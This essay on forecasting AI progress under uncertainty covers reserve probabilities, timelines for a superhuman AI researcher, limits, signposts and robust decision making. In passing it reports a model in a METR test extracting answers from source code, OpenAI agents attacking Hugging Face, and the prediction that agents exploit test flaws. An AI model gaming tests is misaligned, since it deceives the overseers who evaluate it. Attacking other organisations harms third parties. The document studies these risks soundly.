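A forecaster can keep precise probabilities and reserve some probability for possibilities she hasn't thought of. People can often tell that they will probably learn of new possibilities without knowing what these will be, as when an engineer adopts an untested technology. Karni and Vierø (2016) model decision-makers who assign a definite probability to discovering consequences they cannot now imagine. The base rate of earlier unanticipated changes gives a rough idea of how much probability to reserve.

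A forecaster who reserves some probability for unknown possibilities also has to estimate how they would change the forecast date, and she has very little evidence about that. Doing so gives her a single number that she can use in any ordinary calculation of costs and benefits, and that others can score afterwards. The drawback is that her guess about the unknown looks as exact as the rest of the forecast.

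A second option is to give a range. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and represent it with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Wenmackers and Romeijn treat the catch-all this way in one version of their theory, leaving both its credence and its likelihood indefinite. A range lets readers see how much of the forecast rests on guesswork. But if the forecaster places no limits on the catch-all, the range runs from 0 to 100% and is uninformative. Evidence can also widen a range. In one case, a surprising result turned a catch-all credence of exactly 10% into a range from 0 to 74%.

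Probability ranges make some decisions harder, because the best action may differ between the two ends of the range. They also make forecasters harder to hold accountable. A forecaster who gives a range of 5% to 95% will never look badly wrong, and the usual scoring rules work only with a single number.

Finally, a forecaster can decline to assign any probability to the unknown possibilities. In a second version of their theory, Wenmackers and Romeijn make every probability conditional on one of the known hypotheses being true. This is the most cautious option, but a government that reads such a forecast still has to decide what to do. If it declines to spend $1 million to prevent a possible loss of $10 million, it is acting as though the chance of the loss were below 10%, even if nobody has estimated that chance. Some decision methods don't use probabilities, but they need other assumptions.

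### The date of a superhuman AI researcher

The AI Futures Project's latest median forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher fall between May and November 2027. These medians don't show how much probability the forecasters have set aside for developments that nobody has described.

Suppose a forecaster has several accounts of how AI research could proceed, and together they give the probabilities in the first column of the table. She sets aside 20% for the possibility that all of these accounts are wrong. For a precise forecast, she guesses that if they are all wrong, the chance of a superhuman researcher arriving is 10% by mid-2027, 30% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 70% by the end of 2030. To get a range instead, she lets each of these four chances be anything from 0 to 100%. The numbers are illustrative.

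| Superhuman AI researcher by | Known accounts only | Precise, with a 20% reserve | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 25% | 22% | 20–40% |
| End of 2027 | 60% | 54% | 48–68% |
| End of 2028 | 80% | 74% | 64–84% |
| End of 2030 | 90% | 86% | 72–92% |

If she refuses to give the unknown any credence, she publishes the first column and adds "provided that one of these accounts is right".

The choice has little effect on the median but a much larger one on the late tail. If probability builds up evenly between the dates in the table, the median is November 2027 on the known accounts and December 2027 with the precise reserve. With the range, it falls between September 2027 and February 2028. On the known accounts, there is a 90% chance of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2030. At the low end of the range, the probability never rises above 80%, because the unknown development could prevent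 such a system altogether. A pension fund planning for the 2040s therefore needs to account for the reserve, which makes almost no difference to a company that wants to be ready by the most likely date.

The form of the forecast matters most when a decision is close. Suppose a safety measure costs $5 million and would prevent a loss of $10 million if a superhuman researcher arrived by the end of 2027. The measure is worth buying if the probability of that arrival is above 50%. The precise forecast favours buying it, but the range does not settle the choice because it includes values on both sides of 50%. If the measure cost $1 million, even the low end of the range would justify buying it. The conditional forecast would not settle the choice at either price, because it puts no limit on the probability that the known accounts are wrong.

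The forecasts also differ in how easily others can hold the forecaster accountable. At the end of 2027, anyone can score the precise forecast of 54%. Its Brier score would be 0.21 if a superhuman researcher had arrived and 0.29 if not. To score the range, someone would first have to choose a number from it. The conditional forecast is the easiest to excuse. If no superhuman researcher has arrived, the forecaster can say that something outside her accounts intervened. Nobody can show that she is wrong unless she published those accounts in advance, along with the observations that would count against all of them.

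## What forecasters can still assert after a change

A forecaster who cannot reliably predict when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive can still make justified claims about the years ahead. Some depend on facts that a new AI method would not change, such as how long it takes to build a chip factory. Others hold only for the next few months, or only if companies and governments behave in a certain way. To judge a claim, we need to know what has to stay the same for it to hold.

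### Limits on what can happen

The safest claims rule something out because of a physical limit. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Nobody can predict its path for more than 12 bounces, because nobody can measure its position more precisely than the width of an atom. If each bounce multiplies the error fivefold, 12 bounces turn an error of one atom's width into more than two centimetres. The same limit applies to a superintelligence, although a player with flippers can still control the ball by correcting its course as it moves.

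Supply chains set looser limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, estimates that a chip factory takes three to five years to build. A new training method would not shorten this by itself, so a factory begun in 2027 will probably supply no chips before 2030. The report also states that chip production could allow training runs in 2030 with 100,000 times the computation used for GPT-4. That is ten times what the current trend requires, so the limit rules out a million-fold increase by then but gives no reason to expect a slowdown.

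AI capability can grow even when the supply of chips is limited. According to the same review, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result two- to sixfold each year. Three years of this progress would make existing chips 8 to 216 times as useful for training. The estimate of building time also assumes that people build factories much as they do now, which might not be true if AI systems had transformed engineering.

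*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts a fast take-off through physical inventions has to explain how the necessary experiments could finish in time. If a new material requires at least 12 experiments of 30 days each, and each depends on the last, a brilliant researcher might need only those 12 where others need 60, but would still take almost a year. The paper makes an exception for digital research, where tests can be quick. Much AI research is digital, so the argument applies more to how soon AI could transform medicine or industry than to how fast AI software could improve.

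A limit is useless for planning if it rules out only what nobody expected. For example, the claim that no data centre will use more power than the Sun produces will stay true whatever changes in AI research.

### Tendencies and conditions

Tendencies, in Bhaskar's sense, can also survive a change, as long as the mechanism behind them still exists. Larger training runs, for example, tend to produce better models. Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 improved about as much as past results predicted, but OpenAI still discontinued it. The next generation of training runs may cost $1 billion to $10 billion each, so companies could stop enlarging them for lack of revenue even if larger runs would produce better models.

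A forecaster can still say that more computation will keep improving models unless high costs, poor data or a deliberate pause prevents it. Nobody can test this claim if she can add a new obstacle after every disappointing result, so she should publish her list of obstacles beforehand and say how she would detect each one. If progress stopped while computation was growing, good data were plentiful and no company had paused, the result would count against her claim.

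A conditional forecast requires a stable connection between its condition and its result. "If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it will grow about elevenfold in two years" is arithmetic, so no observation could refute it. It is more informative to say that if training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs of 2030 will need at least four gigawatts of power. This claim depends on how quickly chips become more energy-efficient, and it would be false if the growth continued but those runs needed only one gigawatt.

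Even a sound conditional forecast is of little use if its condition fails. In a February 2026 review, Bengio and colleagues wrote that if the 80% time horizon kept doubling every seven months, AI systems could complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027. At that pace, the horizon would take about 18 months to grow from 30 minutes to three hours. The leading systems reached three hours in April 2026, two months after the review appeared. Progress had been faster than the condition assumed, so policymakers could no longer plan around the forecast.

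Readers therefore need to know how likely the condition is. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive by a certain date if nobody deliberately slows down. If there is a 70% chance that nobody slows down, the overall chance is between 56% and 86%, depending on what would happen after a slowdown. If that 70% is instead 5%, the overall chance is between 4% and 99%. The November 2026 forecasts from the AI Futures Project have a condition of this kind.

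### Which milestone comes first

A forecaster who can't predict when two milestones will be reached may still know which will come first. If every kind of AI progress suddenly became twice as fast, the milestones would arrive earlier than forecast, but in the same order.

Some claims about the order in which AI will automate work are true by definition. For example, AI cannot automate all office work before it automates programming, because programming is office work. No discovery could reverse this order, but it gives us no information about the world. Other claims about order rest on evidence. AI will probably match people at most remote office work before robots match them at most manual work, because developers can test software far more quickly and cheaply than they can test robots. This could turn out to be false if someone found a way to train robots almost entirely in simulation.

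Ranking tasks by how hard people find them is a poor way to predict the order in which AI will master them. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems can answer expert-level science questions but still struggle to count the objects in a picture. Even a correct ordering doesn't show how far apart the milestones will be. In healthcare, systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research settings have often taken another three to five years to reach wide use. A forecaster could be right that ability comes before use and still badly misjudge how long hospitals have to prepare.

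### Short forecasts and wide ones

Short-range forecasts require only that the process change little between updates. Epoch AI's capabilities index has been rising by about 14 points a year, which implies 3.5 points over the next three months. If the pace doubled tomorrow, the three-month forecast would be 3.5 points too low, and the forecaster could then correct the rate. A five-year forecast made today would be 70 points too low. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend tracking many indicators in real time, an approach closer to quantitative finance than to yearly assessments.

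Frequent updates don't help with decisions that people must make years ahead. A government that wants a chip factory in 2030 has to start before a three-month forecast can show whether it will need one. For such decisions, the forecaster needs a wide distribution that includes a stated chance of a further break. That chance is the weak point of the distribution, because past breaks allow only a rough estimate of it.

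A wide distribution can still be informative. Suppose one forecaster spreads the arrival of AGI evenly over the next 50 years, giving each year 2%. Another puts 90% on the first ten years, or 9% a year, and spreads the other 10% over the remaining 40 in case of an unforeseen obstacle, or 0.25% a year. If AGI arrives in the first ten years, the second forecaster will have given the arrival year 4.5 times as much probability as the first did, and if it arrives in the remaining 40, one-eighth as much. The result will therefore favour one forecast over the other, even though both allowed for every year. The statement "AGI will arrive at some point in the next 50 years, or not" can't be scored against other forecasts in this way because it gives no probabilities.

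### When the new system is more capable than the forecaster

All these claims are about systems that people understand at least roughly. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that prediction would fail once machines became more intelligent than people. He discovered the problem while trying to write a story about the first person with artificially enhanced intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

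*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described the arrival of superhuman intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge distinguished minds that only think faster than ours from minds that think better. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might not reach a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life. If people are to a superintelligence as dogs are to people, more time and effort would not help them anticipate its ideas.

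Vinge still made predictions about the approach to that point. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily. He expected automation to reach increasingly high-level jobs beforehand. He also described possible signs that it was not coming, such as hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s. His claim therefore allows forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive, but not of what the world will be like afterwards.

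In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the stronger idea that we can know nothing about a more capable mind. He imagines the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so he would guess the same next move for either man, but he confidently expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor to a strange city can predict that a friend will get her to the airport even if she can't predict any of the turns.

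Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* develops the argument with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Suppose you assign a probability to each move the chess computer Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are then the same for both players, but you should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An unexpected move from Deep Blue suggests that you missed something, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You can predict the result because you know Deep Blue's goal and how well it plays.

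A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that there is nothing mysterious about predicting an outcome without knowing the steps toward it. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of a room without knowing when the heating will come on. This is right, but the prediction fails on a night too cold for the heater, so it depends on the surroundings as well as on the goal.

To use the chess argument for an advanced AI system, a forecaster has to know the system's aim, have evidence that it can achieve that aim in its actual surroundings, and expect that nobody will stop it. A rough lower limit on the chance of the expected result is

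P(right about the aim) × P(able to achieve it) × P(nobody stops it)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold. For Kasparov against a weak amateur, all three are close to one. For a new AI system, they might be 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, which gives only 38%.

The aim is usually the hardest part to know. Kasparov wanted to win, and the rules of chess define winning. Nobody can yet read a language model's aims directly, and developers may be wrong about what their training has produced. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, someone who assumed it would solve each problem as intended would not have expected it to extract the answers from source code. A superintelligence might also pursue something that people have no concept for, and then no forecaster could describe the result, even if the system was certain to achieve it. In a competition, forecasters also can't pick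 the winner just from knowing that both players are brilliant and want to win.

Arbital suggests that we can sometimes recognise a system's methods without knowing its final aim. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could infer that it was built to carry electricity efficiently. However, drawing inferences about a machine they have already seen is easier than predicting one. A forecaster could still reasonably expect an AI system with ambitious long-term goals to seek energy and computing power, because these help with almost any such goal. The forecaster would have much less reason to expect this of a system that completes one task and stops.

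Vinge was right that nobody can forecast a superintelligence's particular discoveries, but some forecasts about it could be sound because it would still have limits. For example, it could not play noughts and crosses at a superhuman level, since people already know the best moves.

### Four official scenarios for 2030

A government can use claims like these without choosing a single forecast, for example by writing several scenarios and asking how a policy would work in each. The International AI Safety Report uses four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and treats all of them as plausible.

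| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants but learn new skills poorly | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many digital tasks that take people a month | Moore's law |
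| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

One objection is that a range from a plateau to rapid acceleration gives ministers little guidance, because they already knew that AI might improve a little or a lot. Bengio and colleagues find little expert agreement on which of their four scenarios is most likely, and they give no probabilities for them. Almost any level of AI capability in 2030 would fit one of the scenarios, so the set as a whole can hardly be wrong.

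The objection is correct if people treat the scenarios as a forecast. Bengio and colleagues mainly use them to argue for contingency planning, for which a wide range can be useful. For example, a plan to retrain office workers over ten years might work well in the first two scenarios and fail in the fourth. The scenarios also become more informative as evidence arrives. The gains of 2026 make it very hard to defend the stalled scenario, in which AI reaches fundamental limits soon after 2025, although progress could still stall later at a higher level.

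A more serious gap is that the causes listed for the two slower scenarios include technical limits, shortages and falling investment, but not a deliberate decision to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its training within months of the review's publication. A minister who used only these four scenarios would not have tested any plan against a long pause by one country while others continued.

### Signposts agreed in advance

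A signpost is an observation that people agree beforehand will make them reconsider a plan. Sarma and colleagues suggest two for AI: a system that completes multi-week software projects on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on plans that assume AGI is far away.

They also warn against treating signposts as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI systems have passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that researchers designed to last for years, and no single result changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people dispute what they mean when AI reaches them, which is a good reason not to write an automatic ban into law. But a signpost with no consequences is easy to ignore, so a government could commit to a public review within, say, 30 days of AI reaching one.

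The right signpost depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to what a model can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can respond to wages and employment, provided the government has already set up the necessary programmes.

A signpost must also leave enough time to act. Suppose a government needs 18 months to build a safeguard, which has to be ready when the time horizon reaches a working month, or 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold during those 18 months, so work has to start when the horizon is a little over seven hours. If it doubles every seven months, work can start when the horizon is about 28 hours. With a signpost at 28 hours, the government would start about eight months too late if the horizon were doubling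 every four months.

### Choosing between two policies

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out a more systematic method, robust decision making, in RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They designed it for deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely outcomes are or how to value them. The aim is to find an action that does reasonably well across many possible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

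The first step is to list the available actions, the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, the measure of success and the relationships between them. Suppose a government can build safeguards against dangerous AI now or wait until the need is clear. It does not know whether take-off will be fast or slow, and it measures success by the total cost of safeguards and harm. Building now costs $6 billion, and a fast take-off would still cause $4 billion of harm. If the government waits and take-off is slow, it can build better-designed safeguards later for $2 billion. If it waits and take-off is fast, the harm comes to $30 billion. These figures are only illustrative.

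| Total cost | Fast take-off | Slow take-off |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| Wait | $30 billion | $2 billion |

The government then calculates each policy's regret in each possible future, meaning how much more it costs than the best policy for that future. Building now has a regret of $4 billion if take-off is slow, while waiting has a regret of $20 billion if it is fast. Building now is therefore more robust. It also has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of a fast take-off is above one in six, so two ministers who put that chance at 30% and 80% can agree to build now.

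Next, the government looks for a policy that can adapt, such as spending $1 billion on staff and monitoring now and building the rest when a signpost appears. Suppose this costs $12 billion in total if take-off is fast, because building starts a little late, and $3 billion if it is slow. The largest regret is then $2 billion, which is smaller than under either original policy.

The government also has to test the adaptive policy against surprises. If companies kept their best models secret, the signpost might never appear, and a fast take-off might then cost $26 billion. If the chance of a fast take-off is 50%, the adaptive policy has a lower expected cost than building now only when the chance of missing the signpost in a fast take-off is below about 7%. If the chance of a fast take-off is 30%, that limit rises to 36%. The government might therefore place inspectors inside the companies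 before relying on the policy. If it goes ahead, it should say openly that the policy depends on monitoring that might fail.

RAND applied the method to global sustainable development, using a computer to search far more than two futures. The most promising policy set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted the measures every year, within limits on cost. The researchers then asked a group of colleagues to imagine sharp breaks with current trends, and tested the policy against those too.

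They hoped that one of their many scenarios would come close enough to what happened. But people can include only the surprises they can imagine, so the method doesn't remove the problem of unawareness. It can still help when an unimagined cause has an effect that the scenarios already include. For example, a plan that copes with secretive companies may also cope with monitoring that fails for a reason nobody thought of.

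The results also depend heavily on the worst case included. If the harm from waiting were $300 billion instead of $30 billion, the government could justify spending far more on safeguards, even if that outcome was extremely unlikely. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that appeals to catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. They add that the harm from bad regulation is easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations people never pursued. A government using this method should therefore check how likely an extreme case would have to be to change its decision.

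*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making for AI companies' safety policies. It argues that these policies are good at controlling whether one company releases a model, but weak at coordinating a response to a crisis that affects many companies. This weakness matters because one company's evaluation can harm another, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

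### Statements defensible in December 2026

The table gives an example of each kind of statement, with a date or a test where possible. Its probabilities for a superhuman researcher are one reasonable choice among several, because informed forecasters disagree widely.

| Kind | Statement | Holds only if | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No chip factory begun after December 2026 will supply AI chips in volume before 2029 | Construction and equipment deliveries do not become much faster | Such a factory supplies chips in volume in 2028 |
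| Tendency | Larger training runs will tend to produce better models, unless cost, poor data or a pause prevents it | Developers still train models in broadly the same way | Repeated larger runs bring no gain, and none of the listed obstacles is present |
| Conditional | If training computation grows fivefold a year until 2030, the largest runs will then need at least four gigawatts | Chips' energy efficiency improves no faster than expected | The growth continues, but the largest runs need less power |
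| Ordering | AI will match people at most remote office work before robots match them at most manual work | Developers can still test software more cheaply than robots | Robots reach their milestone first |
| Short-range | The top score on Epoch AI's index will rise by 3 to 14 points between December 2026 and June 2027 | Companies keep releasing their best models, and the index keeps its scale | A rise outside that range |
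| Wide distribution | A superhuman AI researcher has a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 15% chance of not arriving before 2040, allowing for an unforeseen break | The allowance for a break is about the right size | No single outcome, but a poor score over many such forecasts would count against the method |
| More capable system | A more capable AI agent trained to maximise a test score will find ways to raise it that the testers did not intend | The agent pursues the score, and the test has flaws it can exploit | Such agents repeatedly leave flaws they have found unused |
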